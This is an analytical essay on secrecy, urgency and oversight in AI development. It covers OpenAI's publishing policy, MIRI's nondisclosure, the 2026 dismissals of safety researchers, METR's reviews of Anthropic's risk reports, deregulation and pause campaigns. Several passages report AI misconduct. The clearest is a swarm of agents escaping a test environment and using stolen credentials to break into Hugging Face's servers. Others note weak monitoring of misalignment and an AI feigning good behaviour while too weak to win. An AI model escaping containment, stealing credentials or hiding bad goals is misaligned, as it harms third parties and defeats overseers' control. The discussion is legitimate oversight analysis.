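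In the earlier example, 69 advisers with a stake claimed that a window was closing, and 27 of them were right. Suppose 9 of those 27 have evidence they really can't show anyone, and 21 of the 42 who are wrong say the same about theirs. Then 9 of the 30 advisers who say "I can't tell you why" are right, or 30 percent, which is the probability the minister started with before anyone spoke. Suppose an outsider with no stake then sees the evidence and judges it correctly nine times in ten. The outsider will endorse about 8 of the 9 true claims and 2 of the 21 false ones, so an endorsed claim has about a 79 percent chance of being true. A secret claim that an outsider has checked can therefore be as reliable as an open one from an adviser with no stake.

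### Reasons that are dangerous to share

There can be honest reasons for secrecy about AI forecasts. Suppose a researcher expects AGI soon because she has noticed that two existing techniques would work well together. If she explains this in public, somebody may combine them and make AGI arrive sooner. Her observation is an information hazard, or infohazard, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. Szilárd kept the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for a similar reason.

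Secrecy can distort public debate. If people who know how to make a biological weapon stay silent, an essay arguing that such weapons are too hard to make will go unanswered, and readers may conclude that nobody has an answer. Taylor complained of a lack of evidence in 2019, but she would have seen the same lack whether the evidence was dangerous to publish or didn't exist.

One of her readers suggested a compromise. Forecasters could publish their probabilities, say how much of their reasoning was private, and explain the rest. For example, the researcher might put the chance of AGI within three years at 40 percent, but say it would be 15 percent on public evidence alone. Listeners can check her case for the 15 percent and decide how far to trust her about the other 25 points. If she publishes both numbers for several questions, they can later see whether her private reasons improved her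 forecasts.

Publishing a forecast while withholding the reasons can still leak information. Another reader gave the example of the American Space Shuttle, whose official justification, that it would save money, was unconvincing. The Soviets assumed it had a secret use and built their own. A rival who sees a forecast that rests mostly on private reasons could likewise infer that there is something to find. But a forecaster who also hides the forecast gives the public no warning.

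Sharing an idea for building AGI is less dangerous if the idea is wrong, so people have more reason to hide ideas they are confident about. Overconfident people will therefore hide too much and miss the criticism that might have corrected them. Showing the idea to one person both sides trust would reduce this problem with much less risk than publishing it.

### Sutskever's email

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a promise to encourage its researchers to publish. On January 2, 2016, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk, another founder, about an article arguing that open AI research could be dangerous. Sutskever wrote that if takeoff was fast and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer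 to building AI. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its original mission.

The argument is reasonable if both of its assumptions hold. In a slow takeoff, other people would have time to notice the unsafe system and respond, so sharing would be less dangerous. In the email, Sutskever was describing the article's scenario, not arguing that takeoff would be fast. OpenAI could have adopted the same policy even if it thought that scenario unlikely, because the harm would be so great.

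The timing looks convenient. Sutskever added that sharing everything was definitely right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI would share its science while doing so attracted researchers, then stop once the science was worth more to competitors. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding how it had built the model. Either reason would have been enough, so the decision is little evidence of which mattered more.

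Revealing the plan to become secretive wouldn't have been dangerous, because nobody could have built a dangerous AI from knowing that OpenAI would publish less in future. Telling recruits might have led some of them not to join, which would have hurt OpenAI but not endangered the public. OpenAI did tell the public in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, but people who had joined before then for its openness knew less about the plan than its leaders did.

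### Nondisclosure by default

In November 2018 MIRI, the safety group where Taylor had worked, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. One reason, according to its executive director, Nate Soares, was that research into how to make AI safe might also help people make it more capable. MIRI also wanted to concentrate on making progress rather than explaining its work to outsiders, and Soares expected its researchers to think more freely if they didn't have to worry at each step about whether an idea was safe to publish.

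Only the first of these reasons is about infohazards. The others are about working faster, and they are good reasons for not writing papers but weak reasons for refusing to show a trusted outsider the results. A default of secrecy also covers harmless results, because nobody has to separate them from the dangerous ones.

MIRI was at least open about its policy of secrecy. In December 2020 it announced that the research it had begun in 2017, much of it kept private, had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the work to make it their main effort. An organisation using secrecy to look more successful than it was would hardly have volunteered this. But outsiders who hadn't seen the work couldn't learn much from its failure or tell whether publishing it would have been dangerous, since a failed attempt to make AI safe might still contain a useful idea for making it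 more capable.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an evaluation group, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

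OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the firings to METR.

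In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they don't believe they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it, but the IT department failed to do so. She says she then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and believes OpenAI fired the three for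 putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have told it something he shouldn't have. Wang agrees that she opened a sensitive email. The clearest conflict is over OpenAI's policies, which the company calls "clear", whereas the researchers write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" because the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented. Someone with access to Korbak's messages and the policies as they stood in August could probably settle much of this.

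The public can't read either. OpenAI's silence about the details is weak evidence against it, because employers often keep quiet about dismissals for legal reasons or to protect other people. The researchers naturally want to believe they lost their jobs for a good cause. But the dismissals can weaken outside checks even if they were justified. Employees who don't know exactly what the offence was may avoid METR altogether, and METR depends on them to learn what happened.

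The three asked OpenAI to set out rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would also help the company protect real secrets, so it has little honest reason to refuse. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

### The cryptography announcement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government but were withholding their methods, the names of the algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and said these methods didn't share the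 weaknesses.

The infohazard defence is easy to understand here, because a published attack would help criminals and spies before defenders had replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic had also been willing to publish when the danger was smaller. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

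The December claim was easier to check than most secret claims because someone outside the companies had vouched for it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had told journalists two days earlier that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse didn't say whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves. If they hadn't, his confirmation adds less to the American one than it seems to.

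The companies also acted on the claim by moving up their deadline for switching their own systems to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. This will take engineers away from other work, which a company would have little reason to do if it thought the weaknesses were trivial. Outsiders will be able to see part of the change, because a web server has to agree with each visitor's browser on which encryption to use.

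The announcement also made the companies' unreleased models look powerful, which is good publicity, especially for Anthropic, whose shares had been trading for just over two weeks. But the companies had no obvious prior interest in the main step they recommended, switching to post-quantum cryptography. For years, governments had wanted organisations to switch, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies had already called for a faster switch that week.

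A second conclusion in the statement suits the companies better. They argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. Whether this is true depends on how soon somebody else would find the weaknesses. Outsiders could estimate that better if they knew when the discoveries were made and how difficult the methods were, but the companies have withheld both.

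Outsiders also can't tell how serious the weaknesses are. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, published two days before the companies' statement, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite listed three possible explanations for the governments' warnings:

- Someone had found a way to break current cryptography with ordinary computers.
- Someone had found a better method for breaking it with quantum computers.
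- Someone had found a better way to correct errors in quantum computers, so that a smaller machine would be enough.

He said that no public information made any of these more or less plausible. The companies have since said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, which makes the third unlikely. The first two differ greatly in urgency, because an efficient attack that runs on ordinary computers could be used as soon as someone else found it.

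The recommended dates don't settle the matter. The companies will switch by mid-2027, but the NCSC called for urgent action while keeping its existing timelines, which give organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and that he expected any exploitation to remain "the domain of national security". The discovery was useful to his agency because he wanted organisations to stop treating its deadlines as optional, but if the agency had wanted to exaggerate the danger, it would probably have shortened them.

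Companies can sometimes prove that they have an attack. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the complete attack on HAWK was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code and see it recover keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up and much harder to check. If the December weaknesses allow a complete and practical attack, the companies could break a test message supplied by an outside cryptographer without revealing their method. They would have to do this privately, because a public test would reveal which algorithm to attack.

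### Protective and convenient secrecy

Secrecy that protects people usually covers only what would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI hid how to exploit the weaknesses but told people that the weaknesses existed and what to do about them. A company that expects AGI soon could hide the technique behind its forecast and still publish the predicted date and its testing plans. If it hides the plans too, it needs a separate reason, and avoiding embarrassment or the loss of recruits isn't a good one.

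Somebody outside the organisation should see whatever it keeps secret. That person needs enough expertise to find a mistake and must be free to report one. An outsider whom the organisation can dismiss for disagreeing is little better as a check than an employee, and one who sees only selected evidence may endorse a misleading selection.

The secrecy should also end, either on a set date or when it no longer serves its purpose. The case for hiding the cryptographic methods will be much weaker once few people use the vulnerable algorithms, although messages that someone has already copied will remain at risk. The companies said they were consulting the government about what to disclose and when, but gave no date. Even a date for reviewing the decision would make it harder for secrecy to continue out of habit.

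People who know the secret should be free to say that they disagree, even if they can't say why. Los Alamos denied Rotblat this freedom when it ordered him not to explain his departure. A permitted statement could be as short as "I have seen the evidence and I don't think it supports the deadline." This would show outsiders that the evidence hasn't persuaded everyone who has seen it, without revealing any method.

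Suppose the adviser says that his evidence about the rival is too sensitive to leave the room. The minister could invite the head of the testing office in to see it and let her tell the cabinet whether it convinced her. The minister could also agree to keep the evidence secret for two years, by which time the rival is expected to have built its AGI. Spies' names may need protecting for longer, but if the adviser wants the estimate itself to stay secret after that, the minister should ask who would still benefit from the secrecy.

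## When does urgency justify skipping or shortening review?

Suppose the head of the testing office sees the secret evidence and agrees that the rival is two years away. The adviser still has to show that the tests should go. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, examines the general form of the adviser's proposal. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks it needs three assumptions:

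- **A durable lead.** A burst of speed now produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase.
- **A large drag.** Regulation slows developers enough to matter in the race. (Abiri, confusingly, calls this the "low drag" assumption.)
- **A net security gain.** Getting there first protects the country more than hurrying endangers it.

Abiri argues that all three are false, and his evidence is strongest for the first. On Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one there fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China throughout. Abiri attributes the narrowing gap to falling costs, open publication and researchers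 who change jobs.

The test scores probably exaggerate how much the gap has narrowed. Once the leader is close to full marks, followers will catch up on the test even if they still lag in abilities it doesn't measure. Abiri's figures also stop in early 2025, but Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap in December 2026 points the same way. The larger difficulty is that Abiri concedes that giving up oversight might be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive benefits, so someone who expects a fast takeoff can accept all his figures and keep racing.

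His evidence on drag is weaker. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" where firms try out new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent compared with its usual process. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms. Both figures compare a quick review with a slow one, so they don't show that a company facing a quick review moves as fast as a company facing none.

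Little of this evidence concerns AI, and one survey that Abiri offers as early data on AI rules asked investors about digital assets. His most direct example comes from China, where regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. He is right that this shows Chinese developers face review too, but six months is twice the lead that Raschka measured. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

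On security, Abiri argues that governments need rules to deal with AI-written propaganda now, biological weapons within a few years and perhaps uncontrollable AGI later. This is hard to reconcile with his first point, because if rivals catch up within months, strict tests at home may delay a dangerous ability by only months before it arrives from abroad. He proposes international agreement as the solution, but admits that the race makes it harder to reach.

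He also argues against an extreme position. Under the Regulation Sacrifice as he formulates it, every month of speed matters more than any reduction in risk. A minister can want to drop one useless test without believing anything like that.

### The campaigns against state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI told the bill's author that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that national security was a reason to leave such rules to the federal government. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He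 wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

OpenAI and other leading developers had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish their own safety plans, so writing the plans can't have been the main source of delay. Lawsuits were a more serious problem, and a company may have good reasons to fear them, but those reasons have little to do with how close China is.

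China featured more prominently in these arguments in 2025. Abiri quotes OpenAI's March submission to the White House, in which the company warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined "to overtake us by 2030" and that state laws could undermine national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. A five-year moratorium would have covered the period up to 2030, the date in OpenAI's warning.

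Deregulators have a good argument that doesn't depend on a deadline. Suppose that complying with each state's AI law takes two weeks of an engineer's time a year. Complying with 50 such laws would take about two full-time engineers, which a company with thousands of engineers wouldn't notice but which would be a tenth of the engineering time at a company with 20. Laws may also contradict one another or become obsolete before they take effect. In a post opposing federal vetting of models, AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that European rules have delayed products and discouraged investment, and that licensing can protect established companies from new ones. It accepts that the risks of powerful AI are real but says that slowing down is also a risk. That seems right, because a patient who would have benefited from a delayed product is worse off, even though nobody can identify the patient.

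SB 1047 largely spared small companies through its $100 million threshold, although startups that build on larger companies' free models reasonably feared that those companies would stop releasing them. The argument about fragmentation supports a single national law, but the 2025 moratorium would have blocked the state laws without replacing them. Even a bill that includes national rules can override too much state law to be worth passing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds a leaked draft from Anthropic not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

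### Tests that took days

Companies can also shorten their own reviews. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting days to evaluate newer models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

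That reply could be true, because nobody needs to spend a month typing in dangerous questions if a computer can put ten thousand of them to a model overnight. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automated tests are good at repeating questions somebody has already thought of, but finding a new kind of failure depends more on people trying things. A company that cuts their time from months to days is probably searching less thoroughly for new failures.

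The newspaper also reported that developers commonly test an earlier version of a model than the one they release. This saves time without visibly shortening the review, which can last as long as before but leave out any later changes.

The launch party is the more troubling detail, if the report is accurate, because a company that has announced a date, invited guests and told its investors will find it hard to accept bad news from a tester in the final week. The party doesn't prove that the result was settled, since people plan parties for events that may be cancelled.

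### If a rival goes first

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

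Sound reasoning supports this. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by withholding the same help. However, a second model may reach people who never used the first, or give more help than the first did. And if every developer promises only to be somewhat more careful than the least careful one, the least careful one roughly determines how careful they all are. The promise to announce any adjustment is the most useful condition, because outsiders could then dispute OpenAI's account of what the rival had done.

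Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its September 2023 promise to pause unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It also said that governments had been slow to act, and that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports, some with outside review. According to Time, it would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

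Critics read this as a company abandoning a promise just as keeping it began to require sacrifice. A commitment to pause unilaterally matters only when other companies don't pause, so competition is an odd reason to drop it. The reason also wasn't new. Abiri quotes Dario Amodei telling Congress in July 2023, two months before Anthropic made the promise, that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

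Anthropic's best defence is that in 2023 it hoped others would adopt similar promises and governments would then make them law, and that by 2026 it had learned this wasn't happening, or not fast enough. If so, the decision may well have been right, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But the decision is also evidence against OpenAI's 2025 proposal to replace state laws with a voluntary partnership with the federal government. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it decides competition has become too dangerous, which is when the public would most want the company to keep it.

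### What outside reviewers could see

Now that Anthropic relies on risk reports instead of a promise to pause, it matters a good deal whether outsiders can check them. METR has reviewed several. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim.

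Anthropic published its next report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes two admissions in it. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm since February, and it had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. A company that only wanted to reassure people probably wouldn't have volunteered either fact.

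In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the report's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

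A rating that depends on limited AI abilities becomes outdated as those abilities grow, and Jurkovic and colleagues published theirs three months after the period it covered. Their review, which they call relatively lightweight, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

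Access improved soon afterwards. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that the company would have no veto over their risk analysis. METR used this access to reach its November finding that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

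Even so, outsiders learned something they couldn't have learned from Anthropic. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate but more reassuring than the private one. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

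Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because METR can report that a claim is poorly supported but can't stop the company from releasing a model. The social ties are a reason to expect METR to be lenient, but it wasn't lenient on the February report.

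### A government in a hurry

Officials can also skip review to restrict AI. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order called this voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default (RANE, 2026).

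A hurried 19-day restriction is easier to justify than a hurried release, because the government can undo the restriction. If officials believed that a model could help attackers break into important systems, a short halt while they checked would have been reasonable. But they published no standard for judging whether the model was dangerous or had become safe. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration didn't make it public. An October analysis in Lawfare also concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

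The administration had come to office opposing AI rules, so its alarm went partly against its own interest, which makes it somewhat more credible. It is less credible because the company restricted was Anthropic. One suspicion, voiced on Transformer's page, is that officials weren't seriously worried and were pursuing a feud that began when Anthropic insisted on limits to military use of its models. The request that OpenAI limit a launch is some evidence against that explanation, though it was milder than forcing a withdrawal.

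Deregulators had warned about this kind of power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions that have nothing to do with safety. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit this, but they take time to set up, so a government that wants to be able to act within days has to establish them beforehand.

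### What happened with Covid-19

During the Covid-19 pandemic, thousands of people were dying every day, so the emergency was clearly real. Vaccines often take about ten years to develop, but the first Covid-19 vaccines reached the American public in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

Developers saved much of that time by overlapping steps that normally follow one another. Pfizer and BioNTech combined early and late trial phases in a single study. The US government paid manufacturers to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which risked wasting money rather than harming patients. The trials stayed large, with about 44,000 volunteers for Pfizer's vaccine and 30,000 for Moderna's. Their size made them quicker, because researchers can analyze the results once enough volunteers have caught the disease, and a larger group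 reaches that number sooner. Pfizer's final analysis came after 170 cases, 162 of them among people who had received a placebo.

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, in some hospital patients with Covid-19, based on laboratory results and small, poorly controlled studies. It revoked the authorisation on June 15. By then RECOVERY, a large British trial, had compared about 1,560 patients who received the drug with about 3,150 who didn't. Within four weeks, 27 percent of those who received it and 25 percent of the others had died, so the drug had no apparent benefit.

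RECOVERY had started enrolling patients in March too. It took about eleven weeks to produce a proper answer, roughly as long as the authorisation lasted. The trial also found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among the sickest patients. Doctors could hardly have learned that by giving everyone whichever drug seemed promising.

The FDA used the same emergency power for the vaccines as for hydroxychloroquine, but for the vaccines it insisted on large trials and a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. The agency still took three weeks to decide on Pfizer's application, while about two thousand Americans or more died each day, and critics argued that it could have worked faster.

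AI developers can't copy all of this. Vaccine researchers knew what they were looking for and could count infections, but no agreed measure shows whether an AI system is safe. A company also can't always confine a flawed model to a group of volunteers.

### Compressing and omitting

A compressed review covers the same questions in less time. The ministry might spend three of its eight months testing whether the model helps hackers, three testing whether it helps people make biological weapons, and two testing whether it obeys instructions to stop. Three teams working at once could finish in three months. If the rival is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 24 months, the chance that it arrives during testing falls from a third to an eighth. The ministry has to spend more on salaries and computing time, and it may have to build the data centre before it knows whether it can use the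 model.

Skipping a review leaves a question unanswered. It can look like shortening the review, as it may have when OpenAI automated its tests. A company has also skipped a review, however long the review takes, if no finding would make it delay the release.

Developers are sometimes right to skip a test, such as one that duplicates another, has found nothing in ten years, or checks for a fault that engineers could repair within an hour of release. They can also postpone a test when the next step is easy to reverse, such as letting a few hundred users try a model that the company can still switch off. The company can't recall a model once strangers have downloaded it, so it has to run those tests before making the model available for download.

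The adviser may tell the minister that five days of testing would be nearly as good as eight months. The testers could check this claim by running a five-day test on the last ten models, whose faults they already know, and counting how many of those faults it catches.

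## Do people who want AI stopped also lean on urgency?

The adviser treats his two-year estimate as a reason to drop the tests. A campaigner who believes the same estimate could tell the minister to stop building the model, because two years isn't long enough to learn how to control AGI. If the minister's staff searched old memos again, they might find that the campaigner already wanted the programme cancelled three years ago, because she thought it would put illustrators out of work.

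### The six-month pause

The best-known call for a halt came about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree quickly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, counts 31,810 signatures.

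The signers blamed an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. In their argument, this race limits the time left to act. They quoted OpenAI's remark that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and replied, "That point is now," but they gave no date after which it would be too late. Companies have since trained far stronger models without a catastrophe, but the signers never predicted one by now, so nobody can score their claim the way Todd scored forecasts.

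They were more specific about how to use the pause. Laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Developers would also help governments with tasks such as creating new regulators, tracking large stocks of computing power, writing liability rules and paying for safety research. No government could do all that in six months. The organisers may have chosen six months because they thought nobody would accept a longer pause. Or they may have meant it as the start of a longer one, since they asked for "at least" six months. In that case, the pause could have become permanent, as Bostrom feared.

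### One try

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the window for correcting mistakes closes when AI becomes strong enough to kill everyone. Before then, engineers can test ideas on an AI and fix what goes wrong. After that, a single failure would leave no one to correct it, so methods that engineers could test only on weak systems must work on a superintelligence on the first try.

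In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) interprets Yudkowsky and Soares's book as predicting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's central claim is about what happens if AI companies succeed, whenever that is. Showing that superintelligence is thirty years away would make the book less urgent without refuting it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt with no fixed length, and they favour efforts to make people more intelligent in the meantime.

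*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the threshold is the weakest part of the window claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims eventually to automate all valuable work. They expect AI to spend a long time between powerless and unstoppable. Microsoft is in that position now, since nobody can easily shut it down but it can't take over the world. During that time, engineers could find and fix faults in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by comparing AI to captive dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow.

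As Barnett and colleagues point out, dragons don't exist, so they are no evidence about how hard it is to make something safe as it grows. The better argument behind the analogy is that an AI with bad goals might behave well while it is too weak to win, and engineers could then learn little from its good record about what it would do later. METR's October review of Anthropic is a reminder that low risk can depend mainly on an AI's weakness. How much engineers can learn from the middle stage of an AI's growth is a technical question, and both sides could discuss it without mentioning each other's motives.

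### Money and standing

Critics of the campaigners do mention motives, starting with money. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on groups that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Safety groups have recently begun paying for popular videos. One of them, ControlAI, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration.

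Spending on publicity is a reason to give less weight to how often one hears a warning, but it explains less about why the people giving the warning believe it. One way to test whether a motive explains a belief is to ask whether the motive would have produced the belief even if the belief were false.

In January 2026, when someone reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader said it was hard to trust people whose business was speeding up AI. Another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk was low. A former MIRI intern thought these salaries were unremarkable for AI. OpenAI was offering researchers on dangerous capabilities $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares, and Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

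The size of a salary matters less than how much of it depends on the belief. If Yudkowsky could earn $600,000 elsewhere after changing his mind, he has no financial reason to keep the belief. Soares, who was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google, could probably earn more by returning to industry. Yudkowsky's prospects are harder to guess because his reputation is based on his warnings, though an AI company might pay a great deal to announce that he had changed his mind.

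Yudkowsky joined the discussion and said he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, not through MIRI, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind. He had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001, its main funder was paying for work to build powerful AI as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky told him that making it safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s, Yudkowsky declared that technical safety work wouldn't finish in time, and MIRI mostly switched to warning the public.

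The first change is good evidence against the salary theory, since he risked his funding by announcing the worry. But both changes made MIRI more alarmed, so they don't show that its donors would stay if he announced that AI was safe.

Barnett wrote that the case for money influencing Yudkowsky was "very weak", and that money was more plausibly an influence on Barnett himself, who stood to gain far more. In his defence he pointed to hundreds of sceptical comments and posts from 2023 onward, before he had planned to start an AI company. A reader replied that this was evidence against deception but not self-deception, since people will give up a lot to keep a consistent story about themselves.

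Barnett thinks people's social groups influence them much more than money does. If he is right, status is a more serious source of bias than money, including for him. Someone who has warned about AI for twenty years would lose friends and an audience by recanting, whether or not the warning was true. Status could therefore keep people from giving up a false belief, but it doesn't explain well how Yudkowsky came to hold the belief in 2001, when few people shared it.

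Donors also affect which groups survive. Suppose ten groups study the danger from AI and seven conclude that it is small. Those seven will probably find other work, and the other three will raise money and hire. A decade later, every group still working on the danger will be worried about it, so the number of worried groups is weak evidence of danger.

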